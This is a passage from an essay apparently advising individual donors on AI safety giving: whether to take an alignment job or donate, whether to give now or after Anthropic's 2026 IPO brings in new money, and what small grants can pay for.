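If the post stays empty, the organisation loses $150,000 worth of work but saves $90,000.

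The $20,000 column is the fairer comparison. She lives on $80,000 now and would live on $70,000 in the new post. If she is willing to do that, she could also stay where she is and give $20,000. Taking the post beats giving $10,000 only if the runner-up is less than about 93% as good as she is, and beats giving $20,000 only if the runner-up is less than 87% as good.

A lawyer who could give $100,000 a year would do more good by staying in law than by taking a job in alignment, unless the next-best candidate for that job was less than a third as good. A vacancy alone wouldn't be reason enough to leave. People with high salaries should therefore usually keep their jobs and donate, as should people who would only narrowly beat the next candidate. But if our schoolteacher can spare £1,000 a year, she would do more good in almost any alignment job she is good at than by donating. Such a job is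 hard for her to get, and she can donate while she looks for one.

The conclusion depends mostly on the $150,000 figure, which an employer may exaggerate to be polite. The accountant could instead ask about somebody else, such as whether the employer would rather have had the last person they hired or their second choice plus $20,000. An organisation with plenty of money will reasonably ask for a larger sum, because money is worth less to it. The table also leaves out the runner-up's next job. If the runner-up finds other useful work in the field, the accountant adds more by taking the post than the table shows.

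### Giving now or later

Someone who expects dangerously capable AI within two years has an obvious reason to give now. Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half his income, offered another reason last December in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* He argued that many Anthropic employees share his approach to charity and might soon be rich, after which his own money would matter less. At the time, forecasters expected Anthropic to list its shares around June 2027, and people were talking about a valuation of $300 billion.

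Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes what it and its staff have promised.

- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, and there is no timetable for giving the money away.
- About half the staff take part in a scheme for donating shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the company's share at another $53 billion.
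- The seven founders have promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they can change their minds.

Much of this money will take a while to reach anybody. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) says that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day and up to another 35% after the company's annual results. Employees can also put shares in a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving that has no deadline for paying the money out.

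Nobody knows how much of the charitable giving from Anthropic's IPO will go to AI safety, and global health and animal charities are also hoping for some of it. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity, which isn't many for a company with 5,300 staff. The shares also fell below their listing price within a week.

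Suppose our schoolteacher can give £1,000 now or save it for two years at 5% interest. In the earlier example, there was a 30% chance that dangerous AI would arrive by then and make the gift useless. The expected value of waiting is therefore the same as giving about £770 now. If funding for the work she supports also doubles, and each extra pound then does half as much good, the figure falls to about £390. Waiting is worth it only if she'll have found something 2.6 times as good by then, or 1.3 times as good if the new donors ignore that kind of work.

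Large funders can also see the new money coming, and if they spend more now because of it, giving early has less of an advantage. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and her husband try to spend down their resources faster, and Coefficient's chief executive said in July that the organization might grow a lot for the same reason. But large funders need grantmakers to spend more, so giving early probably still has some advantage, especially for small projects that they rarely look at.

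A possible crash in the value of AI companies is a better reason to hold some money back. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that several of the field's main funders have much of their wealth in AI. A teacher's salary doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, so she could still give when they couldn't, though another person wondered whether money would matter much less after a crash. She could reasonably give three-quarters of her money now and keep the rest for a crash, or for a campaign that needs money the week after an incident.

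### What a small donor can pay for

lukeprog expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in their first year. That is nearly $17,000 for every hour they work, so they can't spend an afternoon on a request for £500. Our schoolteacher can. She could pay the retired civil servant's train fare to a workshop, hire a room for ten discussion evenings, or pay somebody to translate a guide for school governors into Welsh. She knows the people involved and will find out within weeks whether it worked.

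Small donors are also useful in politics. Astral Codex Ten says billionaires have most of the obvious causes covered, but some partisan groups, and especially candidates, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money. American law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, so a rich donor can't replace a thousand small ones. Anthropic apparently matches its employees' donations only to charities, so they have less reason to give to political groups. Our schoolteacher can't legally give to American candidates unless she is a US citizen or permanent resident, but she can support a British campaign. A group lobbying the new Congress could use an American donor's money sooner than a candidate for 2028 could.

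Large funders won't support some work even when their staff think it is good. Hazell says funders sometimes have firm preferences against such work, and that grantmakers have to respect them. A donor who finds a group in that position should ask for its budget and give enough to pay for one specific thing. Six months later, she should ask what the money bought. If the group can't tell her, or would clearly have bought it anyway, she should give the next £500 to someone else.
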